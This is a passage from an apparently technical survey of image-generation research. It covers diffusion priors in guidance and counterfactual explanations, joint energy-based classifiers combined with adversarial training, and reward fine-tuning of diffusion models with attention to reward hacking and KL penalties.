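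For guided generation, the group built a separate classifier that takes both the noisy image and its denoised estimate. On CIFAR-10, it achieved an FID of 2.34, compared with 2.81 for a classifier given only the noisy image. It relied mainly on the estimate. Its accuracy fell from 57% to 50% without the noisy image, and to chance without the estimate.

On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, they also tested a robust classifier, which they made by fine-tuning the noise-trained one with the adversarial training code of Kawar and colleagues:

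| Guiding classifier | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained | 5.46 | 194.5 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Adversarially trained on noised images | 5.44 | 142.6 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Also given the denoised estimate | 5.24 | 201.7 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

The classifier that used the prior had the best FID and Inception Score. But the robust classifier's lower precision and higher recall are typical of weaker guidance, and the group does not report tuning that classifier's guidance scale separately. Kawar and colleagues found that their robust classifier had an advantage mainly under strong guidance, so a larger scale might have changed the ranking. The table still shows that a classifier with access to the prior can improve guidance without adversarial training, although the gain in FID is small.

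### Attacks that pass through a diffusion model

Visual counterfactual explanations are a harder test for the prior, because the smallest change that makes an ordinary classifier give a new label is usually an adversarial perturbation. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, attack the classifier deliberately but place a diffusion model in front of it. Let F(x′) be the result of adding a little noise to an image x′ and removing it over several denoising steps. The method searches for the image that minimizes

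L(F(x′), y′) + λ d(x′, x)

where y′ is the new label, x the original photograph and d a distance. The search is PGD with 50 steps and no limit on the radius. Invisible noise has little effect on the loss because F removes most of it, so the attack has to make changes that survive denoising. The method then finds the regions that changed most, restores the original photograph everywhere else, and uses the diffusion model to blend the two.

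This worked well on narrow tasks. The method flipped the classifier's answer for more than 99% of CelebA faces, both for smiling versus not smiling and for young versus old. It was equally successful on driving scenes, where the classifier decides whether a car should go forward or slow down. The changes to the images were visible, such as a different mouth or more wrinkles.

Jeanneret and colleagues also checked whether the changes reflected what the classifier had learned. Many edits from young to old added a frown, so they photographed a person with and without one, and the frown changed the classifier's prediction to "old". Other edits suggested that the classifier associated high cheekbones and red cheeks with smiling. It labeled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red makeup made it more confident. These are only a few photographs, but they indicate that the edits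 revealed associations the classifier had learned and were not inventions of the diffusion model.

The method was less reliable on ImageNet. For three pairs of similar animals, between 47% and 97% of the edits changed the label, depending on the pair and the distance measure. The group says the task is still a challenge.

Augustin and colleagues had also given their ordinary classifier denoised images, but it produced almost no visible change. Two differences may explain this. Jeanneret and colleagues denoised the image over several steps before classifying it, while Augustin and colleagues used a one-step estimate, which an adversarial perturbation may survive more easily. Augustin and colleagues' diffusion model also covered all of ImageNet, so it allowed far more kinds of change than a model of faces. They solved the problem by adding a robust classifier's gradient.

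### The prior with and without a robust gradient

The closest comparison of the two remedies is in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, an earlier study by largely the same group as Vaeth's. The researchers ran Augustin and colleagues' method with several guiding classifiers, with and without the added robust gradient, and kept the diffusion prior throughout. To separate real changes from adversarial ones, they checked whether classifiers that had not guided the edits also predicted the target class.

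The table shows results for 300 ImageNet photographs per setting. "Guide" is the share of edits that the guiding classifier assigned to the target class, and "judge" is the share that ConvNeXt, an accurate ordinary classifier, assigned to that class.

| Guiding classifier | Prior only: guide | Prior only: judge | Robust gradient added: guide | Robust gradient added: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, an early ordinary classifier | 98% | 8% | 99% | 38% |
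| Swin Transformer, ordinary | 71% | 28% | 90% | 64% |
| Noise-trained network | 95% | 30% | 99% | 57% |
| Adversarially robust ResNet-50 | 84% | 69% | 84% | 69% |

When only the diffusion prior constrained the edits, AlexNet classified nearly all of the images it guided as the intended class, but ConvNeXt agreed on few of them, so most were adversarial examples. Adding the robust gradient raised ConvNeXt's agreement by 27 to 36 percentage points for the three classifiers that were not adversarially trained. Among the classifiers used alone, the robust ResNet-50 did best, although it is much less accurate than the Swin Transformer on ordinary photographs.

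The prior also contributed. When the group gave the Swin Transformer noisy images instead of denoised estimates, its own acceptance rate fell from 90% to 35%, even with the robust gradient. The estimates made little difference for the robust ResNet-50. But a robust classifier still benefits from a diffusion model. In the comparison by Augustin and colleagues, adding one lowered FID from 25.6 to 17.6 and raised the share of images in which participants judged the changes meaningful from 48.4% to 62.0%.

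Agreement varied widely among the six classes of photographs. ConvNeXt can also be fooled, so some of its agreement with the Swin Transformer may come from adversarial changes that transfer between the two. The robust classifier made larger changes than the Swin Transformer, and its edits had a worse FID, although FID tends to favor edits that leave a photograph almost unchanged.

The results still support using both remedies when the aim is a convincing image. But if the aim is to explain the classifier, a nearly invisible edit may be the correct answer, because it shows that the classifier relies on patterns people do not notice.

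A prior can produce the desired result by itself, which makes the classifier look better than it is. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that an ordinary classifier could barely add signs of disease to images of healthy eyes, but the diffusion model did remove lesions from images of diseased eyes when guided by the same classifier. This may be because removing lesions moves an image toward what the diffusion model already tends to generate, so the classifier has less to contribute.

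### Optimizing an image at many resolutions

All these methods rely on a trained diffusion model. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, generate pictures from text without one. Their scorers are ordinary versions of CLIP with no adversarial training. As Fort and Lakshminarayanan had done for changes to an image, they write the whole image as a sum of components at different resolutions, here from a single pixel up to 224 by 224:

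x = ½ + ½ tanh( Σᵣ resize(Pᵣ) )

Each Pᵣ is an image of r by r pixels that the method enlarges to full size, and the tanh function keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. The optimizer adjusts all the components at once for 100 steps. At each step, it averages the gradient over three CLIP models and over 32 copies of the image, each with a random shift and added noise.

The results include recognizable volcanoes, city skylines and national flags. Optimizing the pixels directly, without these measures, produced the usual adversarial patterns. Averaging over altered copies and several models gave the image some structure, but the image became coherent only when Fort and Whitaker added the multiple resolutions.

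They call this way of writing the image a "multi-resolution prior", and the mathematics supports the name. Let g be the scorer's gradient with respect to the sum inside the tanh, and let Aᵣ be the matrix that enlarges Pᵣ. A gradient step on every component changes the sum in proportion to

Σᵣ Aᵣ Aᵣᵀ g

The matrix multiplying g is the covariance the sum would have if every entry of every Pᵣ were independent standard normal noise. The method therefore filters the scorer's gradient through a covariance matrix, just as a denoiser does. The effect is clearest in the single-pixel component, whose gradient sums the gradients of all 50,176 pixels in each color channel. Scattered static mostly cancels in this sum, and only a consistent change of color remains.

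This prior is much weaker than a diffusion model. Its covariance is fixed in advance and favors large, smooth shapes, but contains no information about volcanoes or flags, so that information has to come from CLIP. The full-resolution component can still represent any image, including static, so the prior only makes smooth changes easier for the optimizer to reach within 100 steps.

Fort and Whitaker found that the random shifts and noise were crucial to the results, as well as the multiple resolutions. Averaging gradients over noisy copies resembles the randomized smoothing that Kaur and colleagues used, so the method makes the scorer smoother as well as adding a prior. The method is therefore a less pure example of an ordinary scorer than it first appears.

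CLIP gives high ratings to pictures that contain the words of the caption, so the optimizer tended to write the text into the image. The prior's preference for smooth shapes could not prevent this either, because large letters are also smooth. Fort and Whitaker countered it by penalizing similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition".

The evidence consists mostly of example pictures, with no human ratings or FID. Quality varied between captions and runs, and some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason. A generated image had the same distribution of coarse and fine detail as natural photographs, but the choice of resolutions may account for much of that. The results support the limited claim that an ordinary scorer contains enough information to produce recognizable pictures when combined with even a crude prior.

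### Exploiting the prior

A learned prior has errors that an optimizer may find. Jeanneret and colleagues ran their whole search through a diffusion model, yet their images sometimes contained unrealistic artifacts before the final blending step. A KL penalty keeps a fine-tuned generator close to the original model, so it also depends on how good that model is. In diffusion-based purification, a diffusion model cleans images before they reach a classifier, and research has shown that adversarial examples can defeat both together.

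## Classifiers trained to be robust and generative at once

One network can serve as both the scorer and the generative prior. A joint energy-based model, or JEM, is a classifier trained so that its raw class scores also measure how probable an image is. Grathwohl, Wang and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, and later researchers combined it with adversarial training. These hybrids help show how much of a generative prior robustness alone provides, because researchers can add a model of the image distribution p(x) to an already robust classifier and see what changes.

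### A density from a classifier's scores

Let f(x)[y] be the raw score that a network gives class y for image x. A JEM treats this score as the logarithm of a joint probability, up to a constant:

p(x, y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

Summing over the classes gives a density for the image alone:

p(x) = Σᵧ exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

The energy of an image is E(x) = −log Σᵧ exp(f(x)[y]), so probable images have low energy. Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels the normalizing constant Z and leaves the usual class probabilities p(y|x). Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe this as one energy function with two normalizing constants. The constant for p(y|x) is easy to compute because it is a sum over ten or a thousand classes, while Z is intractable because it also integrates over every possible image.

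Classification alone does not determine p(x), because adding the same function g(x) to every raw score multiplies the unnormalized density by exp(g(x)) without changing the class probabilities. In the bell-curve example, raw scores of x/2 and −x/2 give exactly the right class probabilities, but used as a JEM they would make points more probable the further they lie from zero. Subtracting x²/4 from both scores keeps the class probabilities and makes the joint density correct. The gradient of the right-hand class's score is then (1 − x)/2, so gradient ascent stops at the class center, x = 1, without a separate prior.

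The same holds for images. Since Z does not depend on x,

∇ₓ f(x)[y] = ∇ₓ log p(y|x) + ∇ₓ log p(x)

so a single raw score of a well-trained JEM supplies both parts of the identity behind guidance.

### Why the training is unstable

JEM training maximizes log p(y|x) + log p(x). The first term is ordinary classification. For the second, the gradient with respect to the weights θ is

∇θ log p(x) = (average of ∇θ E(x′) over samples x′ from the model) − ∇θ E(x)

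Each update therefore lowers the energy of a real photograph and raises the energy of images that are probable under the current model. Langevin dynamics is the standard way to find such images. It moves downhill on the energy and adds fresh Gaussian noise z at each step:

x ← x − (η/2) ∇ₓE(x) + √η · z

With small steps and enough time, the samples follow p(x), but training allows time for only a few steps. *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* (Knopov, 2026) replicates the original model. Its sampler takes 40 steps per weight update, starting from a store of 10,000 earlier samples and restarting 5% of them from noise. It multiplies the gradient by 1, for which the formula requires noise with a standard deviation of 1.41, but the noise it adds has a standard deviation of only 0.01. With so little noise, the sampler is close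 to plain gradient descent on the energy.

This makes training fragile. The generative part of the loss, E(x) − E(x′), has no lower limit, because training can keep reducing it by raising the energy of the samples x′. Only a sampler that keeps finding low-energy images prevents this.

All four of Knopov's runs on CIFAR-10 broke down after 115 to 132 passes through the training images. In the two runs with complete records, the energy of the samples jumped by about 38 while that of the photographs changed by about 1. The largest weight gradient rose from a typical 13 to more than 70,000, and accuracy fell from above 90% to between 12% and 24%. This fits an earlier explanation by Grathwohl and colleagues that one abnormal image in the store causes an enormous update. Knopov did not keep the records needed to identify such an image.

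Grathwohl and colleagues had already tried limiting the size of gradients and energies, without success. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) reports that taking fewer sampling steps makes training diverge. *No MCMC for me* (2020) replaced Langevin dynamics with a learned sampler and trained 2.8 times as fast, but even its improved images had an FID of about 30 on CIFAR-10.

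### The attack as a sampler

Adversarial training also searches for images the network handles badly and then corrects the network on them. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) and *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) argue that this resemblance explains why robust classifiers can generate images.

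Wang and colleagues compare the two searches term by term. Without the projection, one step of a PGD attack on an image with the correct label y is

x̂ ← x̂ − α ∇E(x̂) − α ∇f(x̂)[y]

and one Langevin step is

x̂ ← x̂ − α ∇E(x̂) + √(2α) · z

The attack and Langevin dynamics both include a term that lowers the energy E(x̂), which makes the image more probable under the model. The attack also moves the image away from the correct class, whereas Langevin dynamics adds noise.

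The weight updates also overlap. JEM training raises the score of a real pair (x, y) and lowers that of a sampled pair (x̂, ŷ). Wang and colleagues insert the sampled image with the real label and split the update in two:

[∇θ f(x)[y] − ∇θ f(x̂)[y]] + [∇θ f(x̂)[y] − ∇θ f(x̂)[ŷ]]

The second bracket, averaged over the labels ŷ that the model predicts for x̂, equals ∇θ log p(y|x̂). If x̂ is the attacked image, this is the adversarial training update. Ordinary training corresponds to using real photographs instead of the samples, so it never corrects the network on the images that a gradient search would reach.

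Adversarial training differs from training an energy-based model with Langevin sampling in several ways. The attack starts from a photograph and stays within a small radius, so adversarial training does not cover most of the images that a long gradient ascent from noise passes through. As Zhu and colleagues point out, the attack also raises the energy of the image with its correct label, −f(x)[y], and training then lowers it, whereas Langevin sampling moves toward lower energy and training then raises it. Both procedures can leave the energy smooth and low around real images, but adversarial training does this by flattening the energy in their immediate surroundings.

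The most important difference is that adversarial training omits the first bracket. Adding g(x) to every score changes this bracket but not the second, so the omitted bracket is the one that contains information about p(x). Wang and colleagues relate it to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the predictions for clean and perturbed images. But TRADES compares class probabilities, so it doesn't determine g(x) either. This agrees with measurements by Zhu and colleagues, in which weight updates during adversarial training consistently lowered the energy of attacked images with their correct labels, while the changes in E(x) fluctuated around zero.

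This account also reveals a flaw in generating images by ascent on log p(y|x), as Santurkar and colleagues did. Since log p(y|x) = f(x)[y] + E(x), the ascent can increase log p(y|x) by raising E(x), which makes the image less probable under the model. Zhu and colleagues maximized f(x)[y] alone and showed examples that look better. They then added an explicit p(x) term to adversarial training, and the Inception Score on CIFAR-10 rose from 7.50 to 8.80. However, the resulting model's FID was 38.2, almost the same as the original JEM's.

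### Two hybrid systems

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, compared the energies of clean, attacked and generated images. An attack changed an image's energy by an average of 10.2 in an ordinary classifier, 5.9 in a JEM and 1.5 in an adversarially trained classifier. JEMs, in turn, gave generated and real images more similar energies than adversarially trained classifiers did. The group's system, EB-JDAT, aims for both properties by modeling the clean image x, its attacked version x̃ and the label together:

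p(x, x̃, y) = p(y|x̃, x) · p(x̃|x) · p(x)

Adversarial classification trains the first factor, and Langevin sampling is used to train the last. To train the middle factor, a five-step attack searches near x for an image with high energy, and the weight update then reduces the energy difference between that image and x.

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, abandoned Langevin sampling. Their method, dual adversarial training (DAT), takes a classifier that is already robust and continues its adversarial training with an added generative loss:

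1. Take a photograph from outside the training set and draw a target class y.
2. Follow the gradient of f(x)[y] for up to T steps of fixed length, with no limit on the total change.
3. Train the network to tell the result from real training images, using 1/(1 + exp(E(x))) as the probability that an image is real.

Step 3 uses the loss of a GAN's discriminator, but the images are generated with the classifier's own gradient instead of a second network. Training raises the energy of whatever unrealistic images the gradient currently leads to. The probability in step 3 levels off at 0 and 1, which limits how much extreme energies affect the update. Adversarial training of the classifier also proved necessary for stability. When Yin and colleagues used ordinary classification instead, the input gradients grew by orders of magnitude. With adversarial training, none of five runs on each of three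 data sets diverged.

DAT learns less than a full density. At an ideal optimum, every realistic image provably has an energy of 0, and every other image has an energy of 0 or more. The energy can therefore separate realistic images from unrealistic ones, but not common realistic images from rare ones.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10. The two groups tested robustness with different attacks, so their robust accuracies are not comparable.

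| Model | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 attack, radius 0.5 | ℓ∞ attack, radius 8 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original JEM | 92.9% | 40.5% | 4.3% | 38.4 |
| SADA-JEM, a later JEM with smoother energy | 95.5% | 31.9% | – | 9.4 |
| Adversarial training alone | 92.4% | 75.7% | – | 28.4 |
| EB-JDAT | 90.4% | – | 66.3% | 27.4 |
| DAT, T = 40 | 91.9% | 75.8% | – | 9.1 |
| DAT, T = 50 | 90.7% | 74.7% | – | 7.6 |

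EB-JDAT's robust accuracy is almost 11 percentage points above that of the best adversarial training method that Jiang and colleagues compared on the same kind of network without generated data. They did not adapt the attacks to their defense, so the size of this lead is less certain than the improvement over earlier JEMs. Reported FIDs for SADA-JEM also differ between sources, and Jiang and colleagues give 17.4.

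DAT is the first of these energy-based hybrids to work on full-size ImageNet, at 256 by 256 pixels:

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 attack, radius 3 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarial alone | 64.9% | 40.0% | 15.1 |
| ResNet-50, DAT, T = 15 | 61.3% | 40.0% | 6.9 |
| ResNet-50, DAT, T = 30 | 56.0% | 37.1% | 5.3 |
| Wide ResNet-50, adversarial alone | 71.3% | 45.9% | 37.3 |
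| Wide ResNet-50, DAT, T = 65 | 58.8% | 40.7% | 4.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L, adversarial alone | 78.3% | 33.4% | 44.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L, DAT, T = 110 | 75.8% | 56.4% | 3.3 |

The ConvNeXt-L classifier became more robust mainly because the norm of the training attacks changed from the ℓ∞ used in its first training. When Yin and colleagues used ℓ∞ attacks throughout, DAT slightly lowered accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, from 59.4% to 57.9%.

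As image quality improved, accuracy generally fell, and on ImageNet the classifiers also became overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 9% to 25% for the ResNet-50 at T = 30.

### The distance to dedicated generators

DAT's best ImageNet FID of 3.3 beats the 4.6 of Dhariwal and Nichol's guided diffusion model from 2021, but DiT, a diffusion model published in 2023, had already reached 2.3. DAT needs 36 steps to reach 3.3, while *Duality Models* (2026) reports an FID of 1.79, and 2.60 when the model generates an image in a single step. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) reports 1.11 for few-step generation. The gap is wider on CIFAR-10, where EB-JDAT's FID of 27.4 is worse than both BigGAN's 14.7 from 2018 and the 1.8 that the diffusion model EDM reached in 2022.

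DAT's FID may also overstate the quality of its images. The method generates images by raising the class scores of an ImageNet classifier, which could partly fool the Inception network, and Yin and colleagues suggest that this explains their high Inception Scores. They also used FID to select both the training checkpoint and the number of generation steps. The version trained with ℓ∞ attacks had an FID of 4.1 even though its images were visibly grainy, with scattered bright pixels. They report no human ratings.

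Almost all of this evidence concerns images. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that researchers have developed and tested joint energy-based models (JEMs) almost exclusively on images.

### The balance between the two objectives

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, used JEMs to ask which mixture of classification and generation agrees best with human vision. They trained 11 models across the range from α = 0, classification only, to α = 1, generation only, by maximizing

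α · r · log p(x) + (1 − α) · log p(y|x)

averaged over the training data. The factor r rescales the generative term so that its weight gradient is as long as the classification term's. Within each benchmark, the architecture and the training data stayed the same. The ImageNet models worked on images compressed by a pretrained autoencoder, which kept the training affordable.

| Human behavior compared with the models | Best α |
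|---|---|
| Which parts of a picture help to identify the object | 0.3 |
| How glossy a surface looks | 0.5 |
| Which distorted image patches look alike | 0.6 |
| Which altered photographs people misclassify | about 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Whether shape or texture determines the answer | about 0.5 to 0.6 |
| How answers spread on ambiguous pictures | 0.8 |

Neither extreme was best on any benchmark. The failure of α = 1 is partly expected, because that model never learned to classify and most of the benchmarks need class predictions. The fact that pure classification was never best is more informative. The shape-and-texture result also depends on the definition of agreement. The preference for shape kept rising with α, so the intermediate optimum seems to reflect accuracy as well. Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that tasks closer to the raw image need more generative training, but they acknowledge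 arriving at this explanation after seeing the results.

In one experiment, the group used Langevin dynamics, which follows the input gradient, to move pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another toward lower energy. This hardly changed the models' answers at α = 0, but from α = 0.3 upward it made the models classify by shape more often. Generative training had therefore changed where the gradient led. None of the models had adversarial training, so the study does not show which balance would suit a robust scorer.

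### How much of a prior robustness supplies

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone supplied only part of a generative prior. Yin and colleagues tested this by adding the parts of DAT one at a time. Adversarial training alone gave an FID of 33.0. Adding the generative loss lowered it to 15.4, and using milder augmentation of the training images for that loss lowered it to 9.1. Accuracy under attack stayed between 75.7% and 75.9% throughout, so classifiers that are about equally robust can differ greatly as generators.

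The extra images used in DAT account for only some of the gain, since Augustin, Meinke and Hein's method uses the same images to reduce overconfidence and reached an FID of 22.0.

Robustness alone also worked better for some networks than for others. On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues started every search from a real photograph and chose the number of steps that gave the best FID. For the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L, the best number was zero because following the classifier's gradient only made the FID worse, so its score of 44.5 is that of the unmodified starting photographs. The ResNet-50 did much better, at 15.1, which is also well below the 36.0 that Santurkar and colleagues obtained from blurred seeds.

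Starting from noise is a harder test than starting from photographs, because the classifier has to supply all of the image's content. When Yin and colleagues used uniform noise for both training and generation on CIFAR-10, DAT reached an FID of 12.0, better than adversarial training alone achieved from photographs. Salvatore and colleagues had found that even very robust classifiers turned most noise into more noise. This fits the off-manifold explanation, in which a classifier needs the generative loss to learn a direction back toward realistic images, because robustness alone doesn't provide one.

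Jiang and colleagues report an even larger effect, but their evidence is weaker. With the robust classification loss alone, FID was 173.5. Adding the energy term for attacked images lowered it to 42.6, and adding p(x) lowered it to 39.7. However, the run with the classification loss alone collapsed partway through training. FID also depends heavily on the starting images. In the same paper, one robust classifier had an FID of 177.9 with one kind and 30.7 with another.

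Modeling p(x) does not make a classifier robust either. The original JEM kept only 4.3% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack. EGC, a hybrid that learns p(x) by diffusion training, had an FID of 6.1 on ImageNet but only 13.6% accuracy under the ℓ2 attack, compared with 40.0% for the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

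## Fine-tuning generators against reward models made robust

Classifier guidance keeps the diffusion model's weights fixed, so the prior limits the scorer's influence at every sampling step. Reward fine-tuning weakens this safeguard by changing the generator's weights so that its images get higher ratings. Long training can degrade what the generator learned about realistic images, which made it a useful prior. This may lead to reward hacking, in which ratings rise without an improvement in quality.

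Developers can respond by making the reward harder to exploit or by keeping the generator close to its original state.

### Training a generator on a reward's gradient

Three common reward models, HPS, PickScore and ImageReward, rate a picture together with its text prompt. They learned from people's preferences among generated pictures. If a reward model is differentiable, one can fine-tune a diffusion model on it by backpropagation:

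1. Draw random noise and a prompt c, and run the denoising steps to get an image x₀.
2. Rate the image with the reward model r, and compute the gradient of the rating with respect to the pixels.
3. Carry this gradient back through the denoising steps to the diffusion model's weights θ.
4. Move the weights a small step in the direction that raises the rating.

The chain rule gives the update direction:

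∇θ r = (∂x₀/∂θ)ᵀ ∇ₓ r(x₀, c)

The reward model's input gradient therefore drives every update, just as a classifier's gradient drives guidance. If the reward model's gradient points toward invisible noise, the generator learns to add that noise to its images and continues to do so after training ends.

Backpropagating through every denoising step takes a lot of memory, so the main methods backpropagate through fewer steps. DRaFT can use only the last step, and AlignProp uses a random number of final steps. ReFL estimates the clean image directly from a late step. DRTune does this too, but computes gradients at only a tenth of the steps, spread evenly over the process.

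The usual way to preserve the prior is a KL penalty. Let p_ref be the distribution of images from the original model and p_θ the distribution from the fine-tuned one. Training then maximizes

E[r(x)] − β · E[log p_θ(x) − log p_ref(x)]

where both averages run over the fine-tuned model's images. The second average is the KL divergence. It is large when the fine-tuned model often makes images that the original would almost never make, and β sets how much this costs. If training could reach the exact maximum, the result would be

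p*(x) = p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and then the gradient gives

∇ₓ log p*(x) = ∇ₓ log p_ref(x) + (1/β) ∇ₓ r(x)

This is the sum used in guidance, with 1/β as the guidance scale. The KL penalty preserves the prior's influence, but the 1/β factor also multiplies any error in the reward's gradient. In the earlier two-dimensional example, β = 0.05 corresponds to a guidance scale of 20, at which the ordinary scorer moved the result 8 standard deviations off the manifold.

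### The lowest reward nearby

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, work on the reward instead and leave out the KL penalty. They treat reward hacking as an adversarial attack by the generator, and they cite Kawar and colleagues as evidence that robust scorers give better guidance. But they say that training an equally robust reward model of human preferences is impractical because it would require a more expressive network and more labeled data.

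Their method, RSA-FT, leaves the reward model unchanged. It replaces each image's rating with the lowest rating in a small neighborhood:

r̃(x, c) = min over ‖δ‖ < ρ of r(x + δ, c)

An image scores well only if all its close neighbors do too, so an isolated peak in the reward is worth little. Finding the exact minimum would be slow, so Kim and Sim take one step of length ρ straight down the gradient:

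r̃(x, c) ≈ r(x − ρ ∇ₓr / ‖∇ₓr‖, c)

The method applies the same idea to the generator's weights. A second perturbation, of length ρ_w, moves the weights in the direction that lowers the rating fastest. This favors generators whose ratings stay high when their weights change slightly. Each training step generates an image, computes both perturbations, and updates the original weights with the gradient at the perturbed image and perturbed weights. The update treats the perturbations as constants.

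For a small radius, the flattened reward is approximately

r̃(x, c) ≈ r(x, c) − ρ‖∇ₓr(x, c)‖

so the method resembles the gradient penalties that make classifiers robust. But those penalties change the scorer's weights, while RSA-FT only steers the generator away from images where the reward is steep.

For a linear scorer w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the lowest value within distance ρ is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − ρ‖w‖, which has the same gradient (w₁, w₂). Flattening would therefore leave the gradient of the ordinary scorer in the two-dimensional example pointing mostly off the manifold, whereas adversarial training could change w. Taking the exact minimum does remove fine ripples, because every neighborhood wider than a ripple contains the ripple's lowest point. RSA-FT can therefore correct a reward that fluctuates over short distances, but not one that slopes steadily in a wrong direction.

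The neighborhood is also very small. Kim and Sim tried radii of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for each perturbation and chose 0.01 for both. Santurkar and colleagues trained their robust ImageNet classifier with an ℓ2 radius of 3, which is 300 times as large if both papers use the same pixel scale.

### How much the scores prove

Kim and Sim first tested whether reward hacking coincides with steep rewards. They defined sharpness as the average difference between an image's score and the lowest score among nearby images. While fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT to raise its HPS score, they tracked the sharpness of HPS and scored the images with two other reward models, PickScore and ImageReward. Sharpness correlated with PickScore at −0.802 and with ImageReward at −0.669. This is consistent with their hypothesis, but the measurements were taken over the course of training, and any two quantities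 that drift steadily during training will correlate.

Changing the reward is a better test. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts from HPD, the data set that accompanies HPS. Every method trained on HPS, so PickScore is the more independent measure.

| Fine-tuning method | HPS, plain | HPS, RSA-FT | PickScore, plain | PickScore, RSA-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | – | 20.55 | – |
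| DRaFT | 26.87 | 28.28 | 20.67 | 20.91 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 32.02 | 20.21 | 21.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 35.81 | 21.96 | 22.13 |
| DRTune | 34.93 | 35.57 | 21.91 | 21.92 |

AlignProp improved the most. Its PickScore was below the untuned model's with plain training but well above it with RSA-FT, and its ImageReward rose from 0.032 to 0.528.

Plain AlignProp barely raised HPS, however, so this is not a typical case of reward hacking, in which HPS should be high and other ratings poor. RSA-FT improved both the training reward and the judge's, so it may have fixed a training run that was going badly for other reasons. It added little to ReFL and DRTune, which already improved both measures without it.

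Stable Diffusion 3, the larger model, shows a pattern closer to reward hacking, though it is faint. Plain DRTune raised its HPS from 30.48 to 31.31, while PickScore fell from 22.40 to 22.33. With RSA-FT, HPS reached 31.86 and PickScore was 22.41.

Kim and Sim also tested the two perturbations separately. Plain AlignProp had a slightly different PickScore in this comparison, 20.35. Perturbing only the image raised it to 21.22, perturbing only the weights raised it to 21.43, and using both raised it to 21.53. Perturbing the weights does not directly smooth the reward model's response to pixels, yet it worked at least as well as perturbing the image, so much of the benefit may come from steadier training of the generator.

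Another weakness is that the judges, PickScore and ImageReward, are also learned models of human preference, so they may make some of the same mistakes as HPS. Kim and Sim added a comparison by 17 human raters, but they describe it as supporting evidence and too small for definitive conclusions.

RSA-FT does not reliably keep the generator near its prior either. Kim and Sim measured the FID between images from the untuned and fine-tuned models, where a higher value means more drift. RSA-FT lowered it from 76.4 to 48.7 for ReFL but raised it from 88.8 to 92.9 for DRTune. Kim and Sim did not test RSA-FT with a KL penalty. Training changed only a small low-rank addition to the weights and lasted at most 2,500 updates, which also limited the drift. The experiments show that a smoother reward can help without a KL penalty, but not that it can replace one over long training.

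### The limits of a KL penalty

A KL penalty may not be a dependable safeguard either. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) fine-tuned image generators by reinforcement learning, which needs only the ratings, not their gradient. The reward rose more slowly with a KL penalty, but runs with and without the penalty showed similar reward hacking when they reached similar rewards. In their view, the penalty mainly changes how long optimization takes.

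An idealized calculation gives the same result. Suppose training could change the probability of each image independently, and raised its logarithm at a rate equal to the amount by which that image's penalized reward, r(x) − β log(p_t(x)/p_ref(x)), exceeds the average. After time t the distribution would be

p_t(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · exp(τ r(x))

where τ = t without a penalty and τ = (1 − e^(−βt))/β with one. The penalty does not appear anywhere else, so both runs pass through the same series of distributions at different speeds. With β = 0.1, the penalized run needs until t = 10 to reach the point that the other run reaches at t = 6.3. The average reward rises steadily with τ, so two runs with equal rewards have identical distributions and identical hacks.

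The penalty keeps τ from exceeding 1/β, which is useful if the damage starts only above that value. Stopping an unpenalized run early would have the same effect, and Liang and colleagues recommend early stopping.

Real networks do not change each image's probability independently, so the calculation only shows that the finding is plausible. The evidence is also weak, because Liang and colleagues report the comparison in a single passage and give no scores, example images or penalty strength.

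Other studies give KL penalties more credit. *GARDO* (2025) considers them effective against hacking but criticizes their cost, since they slow learning and discourage the generator from exploring new kinds of high-reward images. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports fewer of the blank white backgrounds typical of hacking, with rewards still high, when the strength of the penalty adapts during training. It also lists scores for Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, trained on PickScore with and without a KL penalty:

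| Model | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, untuned | 22.34 | 0.87 | 5.39 |
| Flow-GRPO without KL penalty | 23.41 | 1.24 | 6.15 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 23.31 | 1.28 | 5.92 |

At nearly equal PickScores, the penalty slightly raised one of the other two scores and lowered the other. This result is closer to what Liang and colleagues describe than to a clear benefit, although neither of those two scores detects hacking well.

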